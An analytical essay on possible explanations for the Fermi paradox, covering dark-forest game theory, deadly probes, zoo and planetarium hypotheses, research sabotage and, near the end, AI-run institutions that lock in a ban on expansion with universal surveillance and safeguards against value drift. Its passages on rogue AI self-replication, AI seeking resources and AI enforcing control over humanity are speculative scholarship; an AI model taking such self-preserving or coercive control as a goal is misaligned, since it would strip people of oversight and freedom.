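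Waiting is also dangerous for A, because B's technology may advance suddenly. The world's first public steam railway opened only about two hundred years ago. Even if B is harmless now, it could be stronger than A by the time its answer arrives. A therefore destroys B while it still can. Every civilisation that works this out keeps quiet, and the rest are soon destroyed.

*Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence* (Naudé, 2023) sets out the argument as two games, based on a 2020 analysis by Shehab Yasser. In the first, the Earth decides whether to broadcast, not knowing that somebody lives near Proxima Centauri. If it broadcasts, the neighbours can reply, stay silent or strike. Every outcome without a strike is worth zero to both sides. A strike destroys the Earth and gives the neighbours a positive payoff, because they never have to worry about the Earth again. They would therefore strike,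 so the Earth should stay silent. In the second game, the neighbours already know about the Earth and choose between striking and doing nothing. They strike first because, if they did nothing, the Earth could strike them and would gain by doing so.

The analysis of these games is correct, but the conclusion follows mostly from the assumed payoffs. The games assume that friendly contact brings no benefit, that a strike always succeeds at no loss to the attacker, and that nobody else sees it. Under these assumptions, striking is the only way for anyone to gain.

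### When striking first is the best choice

A slightly larger table shows which assumptions matter. A has found B, and B hasn't found A. Let L be A's loss if it is destroyed, G its gain from peaceful contact, and c the cost of a strike. If A hides, there is a chance f that B finds it anyway. If A strikes, there is a chance r that the strike leads to A's own destruction, because survivors retaliate or a third civilisation notices. The payoffs to A are:

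| A's choice | B would never attack | B would attack if it found A |
|---|---|---|
| Hide | 0 | −fL |
| Make contact | G | −L |
| Strike first | −c − rL | −c − rL |

If q is the probability that B is the attacking kind, hiding is worth −qfL on average and striking is worth −c − rL. Striking is better than hiding when

qf > r + c/L

Liu's first axiom makes L so large that c/L and the gain from contact hardly matter. A should then strike if qf > r, meaning that the danger from leaving B alone exceeds the danger from attacking it. If B has a 10 per cent chance of being hostile and a 10 per cent chance of finding A, striking is the best choice only if it has less than a 1 per cent chance of rebounding. Placing an enormous value on survival makes a small risk of exposure as decisive as a small threat.

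The chain of suspicion raises q, and the possibility of a technological explosion keeps q high even when B is weak. But the more civilisations there are, the more of them may see the attack, which raises r. Naudé grants that a civilisation would hesitate to attack if doing so might reveal its position. Attacking is safer when there are very few hunters, but then most civilisations would never meet one. An attacker could reduce r by attacking from a base far from home or by using untraceable probes. The dark forest scenario then looks much like the deadly probes scenario, and Hanson's question about colonising applies again.

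Naudé also mentions attack by radio. The attacker broadcasts computer code that takes over any machine it runs on, or instructions for building a bomb disguised as something useful. A broadcast requires few resources and travels at the speed of light, but it reveals the transmitter's location to every listener and works only on those trusting enough to run the code or build the device.

Distance protects a civilisation that has spread out. If it has 100 settlements and an attack on each has an independent 99 per cent chance of success, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one settlement survives. Any survivors would know that they have an enemy and may be able to work out where it is. Hanson expects that once a civilisation has spread too far for any single disaster to destroy it, it will stop expanding only when it meets another of similar power.

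A frightened civilisation would therefore do better to spread than to hide. Naudé quotes an argument by Miller and Felton that even peaceful aliens might colonise their neighbourhood as a prudent defence, because some distant planet could easily produce an imperialistic species. He also cites a warning from Baum and colleagues that a civilisation which looks expansive invites a pre-emptive strike. The balance between these considerations depends on whether anybody is already watching. Nobody was watching the first civilisation in the Galaxy, so it could have spread safely, and Liu's second axiom implies that it would have wanted to. This leaves unexplained why it isn't visible now.

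The dark forest hypothesis is also not needed to explain radio silence alone. *Game of active search for extraterrestrial intelligence*, which treats the decision to broadcast as a game, considers a galaxy where other civilisations listen, as we mostly do, and none transmits in a way we could detect. Caution or a wish to save resources could produce that silence even if no civilisation hunted others. Hunters would be useful mainly for explaining why we see no settlers.

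### Settlers who notice nobody

Berezin's "first in, last out" argument requires only growth, not fear or hostility. He defines life by growth and reproduction, not intelligence, so his definition covers animals, rogue AIs and planet-sized minds. He reasons that anything that reaches the stars must have a strong tendency to grow, or it would have stopped earlier. Carl Sagan and William Newman had replied to Tipler that intelligent species would foresee the danger of uncontrolled growth and hold back. Berezin thinks this underestimates forces such as free-market capitalism, which can push a society in a direction that none of its members would choose. Restraint by everyone else also wouldn't help if one rogue AI filled the local supercluster of galaxies with copies of itself.

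He also compares the chance that life becomes detectable from space within some range of the Earth with the chance that independently arisen forms of life meet while they are still expanding. Unless there is a late filter, he says, the two have a similar order of magnitude. This seems wrong, because a meeting requires two expansions at nearly the same time. By his figures, an expansion at the speed of light crosses the Galaxy in 100,000 years. If a new spacefaring species appeared once in a billion years, the chance that a second appeared during the first one's crossing would be about one in 10,000. If one appeared every century, the first could run into hundreds of others.

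When civilisations are rare, the first to expand would therefore hardly ever destroy a rival. It would instead take over planets where rivals might later have evolved. Berezin believes that we are the first, so settlers could explain why we detect no other civilisations today only if earlier settlers had arrived and then disappeared.

Brin's "ecological holocaust" has that form. In *Xenology*, Brin describes settlers spreading outwards in a shell, with only the newest colonies able to reach fresh worlds. Older colonies inside the shell have full neighbours on every side and nowhere to send their surplus population. They use up their resources and fight over what is left, and people living in space can bombard a planet simply by redirecting asteroids. His comparison is Easter Island, where, on his account, the settlers destroyed the forest and then had no wood for the boats in which they might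 have left. (Archaeologists now dispute much of that story.)

On this account, a settled planet doesn't produce a new intelligent species. After the settlers die out, evolution has to start again from whatever animals they left. Humans took about 65 million years to evolve from the small mammals that outlived the dinosaurs, and Brin cites a calculation by Eric Jones that settlers could fill the Galaxy in about 60 million years. So a wave of settlement could pass, leave the Galaxy almost empty of intelligence, and be followed by another once some planet had recovered. Brin speculates that such a wave had something to do with the death of the dinosaurs, though he calls the explanation tenuous and would put it near the bottom of any list.

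The replacement objection doesn't apply here, because the agent has removed itself. But this explanation works only if all the old colonies fail permanently. If a few learned to use their resources sustainably, they could resettle their neighbours' empty worlds, and after some millions of years their descendants would occupy most of the Galaxy.

### Why is the Earth untouched?

The Earth's air has been reliably rich in oxygen for 400 million years, and for almost all of that time anyone in the Galaxy with a good enough telescope could have known that something was living here. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could have crossed the Galaxy 400 times in that period. The dates that Hanson used in 1998 put the change to an oxygen-dominated atmosphere much earlier, nearly two billion years ago.

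Alien visitors seem never to have come to Earth. Brin notes that for two billion years the planet had only simple single-celled life. If visitors had carelessly left rubbish or sewage here during that time, that would have changed all later life, even if they never settled.

Suppose that hostile machines have a constant chance per million years of attacking a planet with an atmosphere like ours. For the Earth to have had at least an even chance of lasting 400 million years, that chance must be below about 0.17 per cent. Sandberg and Armstrong (2013), in *Hunters in the dark*, a conference poster on the game theory of deadly probes, argued along these lines that even slowly replicating probes, if they could destroy civilisations elsewhere, would very probably have reached and destroyed us by now. The inference is somewhat weakened because we could only ask the question on a planet that had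 escaped. Still, attacks this rare would not stop civilisations from spreading, because the machines would have to catch each new one within a few centuries, and a chance of 0.17 per cent in a million years is only about one in two million in 300 years.

An attacker might wait until a species develops technology. Benford's probes respond to radio, so only the period since we began transmitting can be evidence against them. People have made strong broadcasts for about 90 years. Given the response time worked out earlier for ships at a tenth of light speed, any post within about eight light years should already have acted. This rules out such posts in the Solar System and around a handful of the nearest stars, unless they are waiting for something we haven't yet built, such as a self-replicating machine or a ship to another star.

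A technological trigger makes deadly probes compatible with the Earth's history, but an attacker that cared only about its own safety would do better to strike earlier, before life on Earth could retaliate. A probe already in the solar system could divert an asteroid towards the planet every 60 million years or so, before the survivors of the last impact had time to evolve into a technological species. Six or seven impacts would have covered the past 400 million years. A probe that waits for radio signals has only a few centuries in which to succeed. The trigger makes more sense if the attacker values life and objects only to competitors, or if living planets are so common that attacking them all would be wasteful.

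The dark forest hypothesis has a more specific problem. If technology can advance so suddenly that one civilisation dares not wait for another's reply, it shouldn't wait for the other's first radio signal either, because its weapon may take centuries to arrive. It wouldn't need a signal to find a target, since a living planet can't hide the oxygen in its atmosphere. Civilisations that accepted Liu's premises would have listed every living planet in range and destroyed them all long ago.

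A defender of the dark forest hypothesis could answer that each strike risks exposing the hunter. If the chance of exposure were one in 100,000 per strike, a hunter that attacked a million living planets would expect to give itself away ten times. If it attacked only the thousand that developed radio, its chance of ever giving itself away would be about 1 per cent. I think this is the defender's best answer, though it depends on the risk per strike being small enough to allow some strikes and large enough to discourage many.

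Settlers would come for the asteroids and the sunlight whether or not anyone had invented radio, so the lack of a trigger can't explain why we have survived them. If Berezin's first expander had started anywhere in the Galaxy more than a few million years ago, it would be here by now. It takes everything, so the gaps that percolation models predict wouldn't have protected us. Brin's waves of settlers could have missed the Earth or passed through long ago. He suggests looking for their ruins among the asteroids, which searches for artefacts could in principle do.

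### Would the attacker be an artificial intelligence?

Naudé argues that any advanced extraterrestrial civilisation we meet will probably be an AI. He assumes that our own development is typical. In his scenario, simple AI grows in scale until it can improve itself, then very quickly becomes superintelligent. Within about forty years it becomes a singleton, a single decision-maker with nobody above it, and over perhaps millions of years it spreads through its galaxy. Since some civilisations may have a head start of hundreds of millions of years, the ones able to reach us should be well past the biological stage.

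The last step is persuasive if the earlier ones are right. A civilisation that goes from radio to superintelligence in 200 years and then lasts a million years spends 99.98 per cent of that time with superintelligent machines. But the machines' makers might still be in charge, in which case any hostility would be theirs. The argument also describes what an attacker would be like without showing that one exists. Naudé calls the odds that humanity is alone "almost vanishingly small", and he gets billions of civilisations by supposing that intelligence arises on 1 per cent of Earth-size planets in the habitable zones of Sun-like stars. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord showed that nobody knows enough about the origin of life to be that confident.

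If the attacker is an AI, deadly probes become more plausible, since a machine can wait for millions of years. Displacement changes little, as Berezin already allows for a rogue AI. The dark forest becomes less plausible. An AI with copies around many stars can't lose everything to one strike, so L is no longer overwhelming, and the drawbacks of attacking and the possible gains from contact start to matter. The AI's most likely victim is also a young civilisation on one planet, the kind it has least reason to fear in the near future.

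Naudé also raises doubts, citing a suggestion by Gale and colleagues that superintelligent machines might prefer to cooperate or keep apart because they lack the evolutionary history that made humans fear rivals. This is only partly reassuring, because Lane's argument that such machines would preserve themselves and seek resources doesn't depend on evolution. Naudé also mentions Michael Lampton's idea that an advanced civilisation would have no need to travel, because it would explore with remote sensing far beyond ours and make whatever it wanted at home.

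He nevertheless concludes that humanity should develop AI faster, because it may need AI to detect alien machines and defend itself against them. The Earth's history gives little support for such urgency. If attackers target living planets, the chance of an attack is at most 0.17 per cent per million years, or less than two in ten million per century, so spending an extra century on making our own AI safe would add almost nothing to the danger. If they target technology instead, the Earth's history does not show that the risk is low. But in that case building a superintelligence and expanding into space could provoke them, and Naudé himself recommends that we keep radio silence and avoid looking expansive. A newly built AI would also face one with a head start of perhaps millions of years.

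## Confinement without destruction

The Earth's undisturbed history is consistent with a power that deliberately leaves young civilisations alone. Olaf Stapledon described such restraint in his novel *Star Maker* (1937), and in 1973 John Ball gave the idea its usual name, the zoo hypothesis. Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024) quotes his suggestion that extraterrestrials "have set us aside as part of a wilderness area or zoo". Animals can usually leave a wilderness area, however, so the idea explains why civilisations don't reach space only if someone also stops them from leaving.

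### Four claims under one name

Discussions of the zoo hypothesis often combine four separate claims: that extraterrestrials avoid contact with us, that they keep settlers out of systems like ours, that they would stop us from leaving, and that they falsify what we see.

Ball's proposal is about contact, and it doesn't require the watchers to stop us from spreading into space. They do have to control their own trespassers and avoid revealing themselves by accident. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) lists the versions he considered, which range from a strict ban on visits, through discreet fieldwork and occasional meddling, to an experiment on the whole planet. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) takes seriously the possibility that the watchers are waiting for us to get in touch first.

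In Martyn Fogg's interdict hypothesis (1987), the powers that have settled the Galaxy agree not to contact inhabited systems or settle in them, which would explain why nobody took the Earth before humans evolved. In Stephen Baxter's more extreme planetarium hypothesis (2001), an advanced civilisation has built an illusion around us that makes the universe look empty.

| Claim | What the others do | Does it stop a civilisation from reaching space? |
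|---|---|---|
| Zoo | Watch without making contact | Not unless they also turn back anyone who leaves |
| Interdict | Keep settlers out of inhabited systems | Not unless the ban covers empty systems too |
| Confinement | Turn back or disable whatever tries to leave | Yes |
| False sky | Control what a civilisation sees, or the whole world it lives in | Yes, if they can't or won't extend the illusion to other stars |

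Neither the zoo nor the interdict explains an empty sky without further assumptions. If the watchers let every civilisation go once it could travel, the Galaxy would fill up with the civilisations they had released, and all of these would also have to hide for the sky to look empty. The interdict leaves empty systems open to settlement, and Hanson argues that we would know by now if somebody had aggressively colonised most of the nearby stars and left ours as a reserve.

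Either idea becomes a filter only if the outside agent also watches for departures, can stop them, and has a reason to do so. The reason is the hardest part to supply, since it would be odd for anyone who values a species' free development to confine it. Centauri Dreams' *Can the ‘Zoo Hypothesis’ Be Saved?* (2024) mentions the idea that we are quarantined because we threaten the existing order, but describes such a threat as hard to imagine. Launching a self-replicating probe would be one way we could pose it. A power that protects many inhabited planets would also have to consider visits between them, but it could prevent those by guarding the planets. It would need to keep us at home only if it also wanted the empty systems left empty.

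Nothing stopped the Voyager probes, so any barrier must either lie further out or let harmless craft through.

### Hanson's common zoo

Hanson would not be surprised if a few places were nature reserves, but he finds it hard to believe in a "common zoo", in which almost all the matter we can see lies in reserves. Reserves would have to be that extensive to explain why distant galaxies look as natural as our own.

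His first objection is that it requires uniform preferences. Powers that have never met would have to agree on how much to preserve and in what form, and none of them could want visible gardens, meaning regions that somebody has only partly rebuilt. Policing would also take a lot of resources, because the enforcers would have to search a vast space and catch everyone who slipped in to settle or tried to signal to the inhabitants.

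Defectors would also have an advantage. Studying untouched star systems provides information, but the millionth system studied would reveal less than the first, whereas a group that uses a system gets all its matter and energy. Even at growth of 0.001 per cent a year, a rate that Hanson puts below the historical human one, a population with unlimited resources would multiply by about 10⁴³ in ten million years, so a real one would run out of galaxies long before then.

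The equipment needed for policing depends on how strong the offender is. A few tonnes of machinery at each post might be enough to disable the first starship of a species like ours, but would be useless against a rebel power with the industry of a thousand stars. A police force able to fight such a power would need industry of its own, which we might see. The wardens would therefore do best to act while the offender was still weak. A common zoo has a reason to confine newcomers that an ordinary zoo lacks, because any newcomer allowed to leave home might defect.

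Hanson allowed that the stars around us could be fully settled without our noticing, with the Earth an ordinary reserve among them. Large-scale engineering may be impossible, the most efficient structures may happen to look natural, or astronomers may have misunderstood what they see. But in that case other civilisations have reached space and nobody has stopped them. He also considered advanced life that lives on dark matter, but everyone would still have to agree to leave the stars alone. He thought the common zoo unlikely, and used it to show how much one has to assume to explain the silence by social causes alone.

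### Could one rule hold across the Galaxy?

Controlling one galaxy would be easier than controlling the whole visible universe, and a single early civilisation might have set the rules for everyone who came later. *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* (Hair, 2011) simulated how long the first civilisation would have had the Galaxy to itself, drawing the dates at which civilisations appear from a bell curve. Most dates fall near the middle, but the earliest come from the thin tail, where they are far apart. According to Forgan, the first civilisation could be alone for up to 300 million years, though when he repeated the exercise in 2011 with 10,000 runs, the longest gap was about two billion years.

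To test whether each civilisation could pass its rules on to its successor in time, Forgan calculated

H = c²T² − d²

where T is the time between their arrivals, d the distance between them, and c the speed of light. If H is negative, the message arrives too late. He placed between 100 and 10,000 civilisations at random in a flat ring 7 to 9 kiloparsecs from the galactic centre, with arrival dates scattered around 13 billion years with a standard deviation of up to 1.5 billion. H kept switching between positive and negative, so the chain of culture kept breaking. In a more detailed simulation of a crowded galaxy, the chain never really formed.

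The paper seems to contain a mistake that exaggerates this result. Forgan says that an H of about 2,000 square kiloparsecs allows roughly 50 million years of signalling. The square root of that is about 45 kiloparsecs, which light crosses in about 146,000 years. If his programs used the same conversion, they simulated light travelling over 300 times too slowly.

With the right speed, the chain can break only if two successive civilisations arise within about 59,000 years of each other, since light needs no longer than that to cross the ring. The average distance between two points in the ring is about 33,000 light years. For the widest spread of dates, I get the following number of breaks:

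| Civilisations over the Galaxy's history | Expected breaks in the chain |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 6 |
| 10,000 | about 600 |

Forgan's conclusion holds for a crowded galaxy, but if there have been only a hundred civilisations, distance probably wouldn't break the chain. It could still break if a civilisation changed its mind or died before its successor appeared.

In 2016 Forgan took lifetimes into account and asked how many separate groups would form. His program sorts civilisations by arrival date and makes the earliest one a leader. Others join its group if its signals reach them before they emerge and if their lifetimes overlap the leader's. The earliest civilisation left over then leads a second group, and so on until every civilisation belongs to a group. He ran each setting 30 times. With lifetimes of about 100,000 years and a standard deviation of a million years in arrival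 dates, the number of groups fell to about three once there were more than 1,000 civilisations. With a standard deviation of 100 million years, every civilisation was its own group until there were more than 300. He called the usual outcome "Galactic Cliques", as opposed to a single Galactic Club.

For 500 civilisations, a single club formed only if their average lifetime was more than about 250,000 years. This threshold is doubtful because, even with the narrowest spread of dates, the first and last civilisations arrive about six million years apart. A leader that lived for 250,000 years could not have met them all under the rule Forgan describes. He concludes more cautiously that a single club requires lifetimes much longer than a million years and civilisations that all arrive at nearly the same time.

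He also concludes that one ancient, long-lived civilisation would not unite the Galaxy. But he tested this by making lifetimes more variable around a low average, not by giving one civilisation a life of billions of years. Light crosses his ring in about 65,000 years, so a first civilisation that never died could have a message waiting for almost every later one.

Both studies are also about persuasion. But Hair's first civilisation would have had a head start of 300 million years, 150 times the two million years Hart gives for crossing the Galaxy. That would have been ample time to station machines throughout the Galaxy, which could enforce a rule on newcomers who had never agreed to it. Forgan thinks a uniform zoo policy would most likely be imposed. The difficulty, as for any such agent, would be keeping the same purpose for billions of years.

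### A zoo or nobody

In *Nature Astronomy* at the end of 2023, Ian Crawford and Dirk Schulze-Makuch asked whether the absence of other civilisations comes down to "the zoo hypothesis or nothing". According to Centauri Dreams' *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024), they argue by elimination. Interstellar flight must be possible, since even craft as slow as the Voyagers could explore the Galaxy in a fraction of its age. They regard models that leave our region unvisited for four billion years as mathematically valid but implausible. Short lifetimes or a preference for staying at home would explain the absence only if they applied to every civilisation.

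Like Hart's, this argument relies on variety among civilisations. The more civilisations there have been, the more expansionist ones there should be, but we see none. Either there have been very few civilisations, or the others are hiding from us.

The same reasoning counts against the zoo hypothesis, because every civilisation has to obey the rules. Crawford (2026) makes this point in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, noting that an optimistic version of the Drake equation, with one new civilisation a year, implies about ten billion over the Galaxy's history. If each decided independently whether to obey, there would be an even chance of no violations only if each had no more than about a one in 14 billion chance of breaking the rules. Crawford concludes that the optimistic values are wrong, probably because one of the biological steps is very improbable. If the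 only options are a zoo or no other civilisations, this argument strongly favours the second.

Crawford and Schulze-Makuch considered two ways to defend the zoo hypothesis. One is Ronald Bracewell's idea that the first civilisation acts pre-emptively and sets rules for those that follow. The other is Amri Wandel's 2022 suggestion that if the watchers care only about technological societies, they need to hide for just a few hundred or a few thousand years. But as a reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out, however briefly the watchers hide, someone must have kept settlers off the Earth for its entire history, or they would be living here now. An arrangement among our present neighbours would not be enough, because stars move relative to one another as the Galaxy rotates, and the neighbours change.

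The science fiction writer James Cambias thinks that a zoo can't be kept secret, because any civilisation able to run one gives off heat, radio waves and laser light. The further away it lives, the bigger and more powerful it must be to reach us. It also has to tell other travellers where the border is. Shooting at ships without warning wouldn't make that clear, and a power that controls many stars might shoot back. The argument about visibility goes too far if small automatic posts can run the zoo, since we couldn't detect them. The argument about borders is better. A zoo in a busy galaxy needs either warning signs that every newcomer can read but we can't, or enough force to do without them.

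Another reply is that the list of alternatives is incomplete. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) assumes that the most mundane physically possible explanation is the most likely, and proposes that technology has limits, which would restrict both what civilisations can build and their motives for exploring. Such limits would apply to every civilisation, so the argument from variety doesn't count against them. The Voyagers' speed doesn't show that a machine could reach another star, because at that speed the nearest is about 75,000 years away and nobody knows whether a machine can work for that long. The list also omits a single destroyer that acts on every civilisation, though the Earth's long survival is some evidence against this.

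Even a zoo of the kind Crawford and Schulze-Makuch discuss would only partly explain what halts civilisations, because the other civilisations in it have reached space and are concealing the fact.

### False skies and simulations

Baxter's planetarium would solve the problem of concealment, because its builders could hide any number of stars, borders and warning signs behind a false image. He supposed that the builders were a civilisation that commands the energy of a whole galaxy. He estimated that they could perfectly simulate a world containing our present civilisation, but that no conceivable machine could do the same for a human culture spread over about 100 light years.

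If he is right, then before we settled a region that large, the builders of a perfect illusion would have to turn us back, accept flaws that we might notice, or end the illusion. Confinement would then result from the difficulty of maintaining the illusion, and would not require hostility or fear of competition.

The same reasoning applies if we and our world are simulated on somebody's computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has listed the shutdown of such a simulation as one way humanity could end. Suppose that the operators have enough computing power to simulate a thousand times the present human population, and that the power needed rises in proportion to the number of minds. If the population grew by 1 per cent a year, it would exceed that limit in about 700 years, possibly before we had reached many other stars. The operators might respond by simulating us in less detail, slowing the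 program, or preventing growth. Or they might have built the simulation to find out how civilisations spread, in which case they would want it to continue.

However, the silence doesn't support either idea. The case for a filter rests on the number of stars, their ages and the physics of travel, all of which we learned by looking at the sky. If the sky is false, we no longer know that there are 10²² stars, or that anyone was ever in a position to settle them. In a simulation with one inhabited planet, there are no aliens because the operators chose not to include any, and the operators have not yet stopped any civilisation. At least one civilisation must also have gained enough technological power to build the computer, in a universe we know nothing about.

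### A neighbour that restrains us

Hanson, who argued against the common zoo in 1998, has since described a much smaller kind of confinement. In blog posts from 2021 onwards, he asked what would have to be true if some UFO reports were of alien craft. Aliens close enough to visit should be either very rare or very visible, so he conjectured that any visitors are related to us. The Sun formed in a cluster with many other stars, and rocks could have carried life between their planets while the stars were close together. If life is extremely rare but reached this cluster, we might share an otherwise empty part of the universe with one or more related civilisations.

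A sibling that developed technology long before us might then have forbidden its own expansion, perhaps because a central government feared that distant colonies would escape its control. Such a ban would be pointless if we filled the Galaxy instead. So the sibling would have a reason to find us and keep us at home too, by force or by winning enough respect to influence us.

This supplies the motive that the ordinary zoo hypothesis lacks, and it doesn't require independent civilisations to agree. Forgan's argument about cliques and Hanson's own objections to the ordinary zoo hypothesis therefore don't apply to it. Crawford objects to alien explanations of UFOs partly because visitors here would imply a crowded galaxy, for which there is no other evidence. This would answer that objection too. His other objections remain, since nobody has produced persuasive evidence that any sighting involves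 extraterrestrial technology.

The assumptions are demanding. Life must have travelled between young stars and survived, which nobody has shown to be possible. In 1998 Hanson considered that life might have begun before the Solar System and spread here, which would have given the hard steps more time, but he treated this as one possibility among several. The sibling must also have developed before us by chance, quite possibly by a hundred million years or more, since nothing synchronises evolution on separate planets. It must have maintained its ban for all that time, and it must have found us even though the stars of the Sun's birth cluster scattered around the Galaxy long ago.

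A government that forbids colonies because it can't control them would have to send ships or machines many light years away to confine humanity. Because this expedition would need the power to restrain a whole civilisation and the ability to maintain itself while it waited, it would be the kind of colony the government feared. The government might think one well-designed expedition safer than an uncontrolled humanity, but the expedition would have to remain loyal for as long as humanity remained a threat.

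Even if all of this were true, the sibling could stop only its own relatives, meaning us and perhaps a few others from the same cluster. The rest of the visible universe would be empty because life hardly ever begins, which the conjecture assumed from the start.

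## Stopping technological progress while the civilisation survives

An agent could keep a civilisation at home by preventing it from ever developing the means to leave, without attacking it or guarding its borders. In a permanent stall, a civilisation survives but never gains, or never gets to use, the technology to spread to other stars. "Never" here means until its planet becomes uninhabitable, which will probably happen to the Earth in one to two billion years.

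### Delays and collapses

A shorter halt only delays civilisations, which explains very little of their absence from space. If civilisations have reached our stage at a steady rate for five billion years, and each is then held back for 10,000 years, the delay accounts only for those that reached it in the last 10,000 years, about two in a million. The others would already have been free to leave. The delay also adds only half a per cent to the two million years that Hart allowed for crossing the Galaxy. Hanson calls even a million years cosmologically short.

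If the survivors rebuild, a collapse is also only a delay. In their newsletter *Future Matters*, van der Merwe and Stafforini summarise an analysis by Luisa Rodriguez, who puts humanity's chance of recovering from a collapse at 97 per cent or more. Several societies invented agriculture independently, and industry followed only about 10,000 years later. Survivors would probably also inherit some tools and knowledge, though severe and lasting environmental damage could make recovery harder.

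If Rodriguez is roughly right, repeated collapse makes a poor filter. Suppose a civilisation has only a 1 per cent chance of settling space each time it reaches our stage, and otherwise collapses, with a 97 per cent chance of recovering. Its chance of getting out eventually is

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03)

or about 25 per cent. At 10,000 years per attempt, the whole process would take about 250,000 years on average.

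A natural limit on technology could stop progress permanently without any agent imposing it. An agent would make a difference only by stopping progress that would otherwise continue.

### Sabotaging research

In Liu Cixin's trilogy, of which *The Dark Forest* is the second volume, the inhabitants of the planet Trisolaris send an invasion fleet that needs about 400 years to reach Earth. They fear that human science will overtake theirs before the fleet arrives, so they send ahead "sophons", computers built into single protons, which spy on people and falsify the results of particle accelerator experiments. This prevents physicists from learning anything new about the basic structure of matter.

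Nobody knows how to build a sophon, or whether one is possible. But the idea is a useful thought experiment for asking what a saboteur would have to block.

Blocking new physics would not be enough to keep a civilisation from spreading into space. Hanson wrote in 1998 that slow, self-sufficient interstellar ships would be nearly feasible already if we were rich enough to build them. The astrophysicist Robin Corbet cites two faster designs in *A Less Terrifying Universe?*. Project Daedalus, a study published in 1978, examined a fusion rocket that could in theory reach 12 per cent of light speed, fast enough to get to the nearest star in about 35 years. Breakthrough Starshot, a more recent proposal, would use lasers on Earth to push tiny probes to 20 per cent of light speed. Both designs rely on known physics, though building them would take money and engineering. A machine meant to settle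 a system rather than fly past it would also have to be able to copy itself.

Likewise, in Liu's story, humans build a large space fleet within two centuries despite the sophons. A single Trisolaran probe destroys it, but several ships escape into deep space.

A saboteur who wanted a permanent stall would therefore have to spoil engineering as well, and block every route into space, whether the travellers were people, frozen embryos or machines. Particle physics is an unusually easy target because a few large machines produce the data and nobody can check the results by eye, whereas an engineer whose pump fails can try another. To make every promising reactor, sealed habitat and self-copying factory fail, the saboteur would have to tamper with thousands of workshops without anyone noticing a pattern. Disabling the finished ship would be much simpler, but that would be confinement rather than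 stopping technological progress.

The Trisolarans also need to stop human progress for only 400 years. They are coming to take the planet, so the replacement objection applies fully to them. To explain an empty sky, a saboteur would have to keep holding civilisations back for a billion years or more and never use their worlds.

### A government that bans expansion

A civilisation could also forbid itself to spread into space. If its people can still change their minds, this is self-restraint and involves no outside agent, but while it lasted it would have the same effect as being stopped by one.

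Hanson thinks a lasting halt would take far more than a ban on interstellar travel, because selection favours those who expand. He argues that control over our own genes wouldn't end this selection, though it would change how people pass on their differences and make new ones appear faster. He thinks a halt would take a world government that controls childbearing, growth and ideas, and that is undemocratic enough to stop the same selection from working through politics.

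A calculation shows why he asks for so much. Suppose one person in a million belongs to a group that wants to leave, and the group grows 0.1 percentage points a year faster than everyone else. It will make up half the population in about 14,000 years. If the advantage is only 0.01 points, this takes about 140,000 years, which is still a very short time for a filter. A democratic government would then lose the vote on the ban, and an undemocratic one would rule a population half of which opposed the ban.

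Enforcing the ban itself would take less control than Hanson suggests. A starship, or the laser that launches a small one, is large and uses a lot of energy, so inspectors could look for these without controlling families or newspapers. The wider controls are meant to keep the government and its policy in place. No government has managed this for long, and Nazi Germany, which Hitler intended to last a thousand years, fell after twelve.

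### An AI that enforces the ban

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all the causes that have made states unstable: foreign powers invade, leaders die and their successors want something else, new technologies favour new values, and soldiers or officials rebel. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, so the argument doesn't depend on superintelligence. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such AI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue a fixed goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

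An institution could aim to keep everyone on the planet. It would count as an outside agent once its founders could no longer reverse their decision to create it.

Maintaining a ban on technological progress would first require preserving what its founders wanted. Later generations can argue about what a written constitution means in circumstances the founders never imagined. An AI that had discussed the ban at length with the founders could instead be stored whole and questioned about new cases.

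Digital data can also last far longer than any one machine. Suppose each copy of a stored digit has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong at the next check, and errors in different copies are independent. The chance that the majority is wrong is then about three in a million with three copies, one in 100 million with five, and five in 10¹⁶ with eleven. Because a meteorite or an earthquake could destroy every copy in one building, the institution would keep copies all over the Earth and replace any it lost.

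An AI with perfect memory could still change its purpose, because it has to learn about a changing world and may come to interpret its instructions differently. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions. Whenever a hard case arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI, or start many copies, present the arguments to them in different orders and have them vote. It could frequently reset its working systems to a tested state. It could also have copies that had learned less supervise those that had learned more.

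A very cautious institution might go further and stop all research in philosophy, or all technological progress, to prevent any situation its founders hadn't considered. It could then freeze a civilisation's technology to protect its own values, even if it had no view about space travel.

The remaining danger would be rebellion. The institution wouldn't need human soldiers or officials, so nobody could bring it down by refusing to work. To catch active opponents, it could, at the extreme, assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues cite a 2022 price of about $10 an hour for computing power that probably matches or exceeds a human brain's. At that price, watching eight billion people day and night would cost about $700 trillion a year, several times what the world economy produces. But computing has historically become between 6 and 300 times cheaper each decade, so they don't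 expect the cost to remain prohibitive. They also think less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it covered weapons and unauthorised space travel. Anyone who got away could build a rival civilisation, so even a dominant institution with quite different goals would have a reason to control who leaves.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that all this is feasible. They are confident that a society could store its values and defend itself against rebels, but less sure that people can build an AI that reliably pursues its founders' goals, which nobody yet knows how to do, or that the AI's values would never drift. They also mention that centralised power might make a world more vulnerable to hacking. They are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so by stagnating completely. They think it more likely than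 not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years if no aliens interfere.

### How long the ban must last

It matters a great deal whether a lock-in has to last for millions or trillions of years. *Until the stars burn out*, a forum post about the stakes of such lock-ins, notes that even a minute yearly chance of the lock-in ending adds up over cosmic time. If that yearly chance, k, is about seven in ten billion, a civilisation with a billion years ahead of it has an even chance of never being released.

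For a thousand civilisations instead of one, each with its own enforcer, an even chance that none gets out in a billion years requires a k of about seven in ten trillion, or an average lifetime of 1.4 trillion years. A million years of stability would be far too short. Finnveden and colleagues expect that institutions could become more stable with experience, so k might fall over time and most failures might come early. But an early failure would still release a civilisation.

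### Would the enforcer stay at home?

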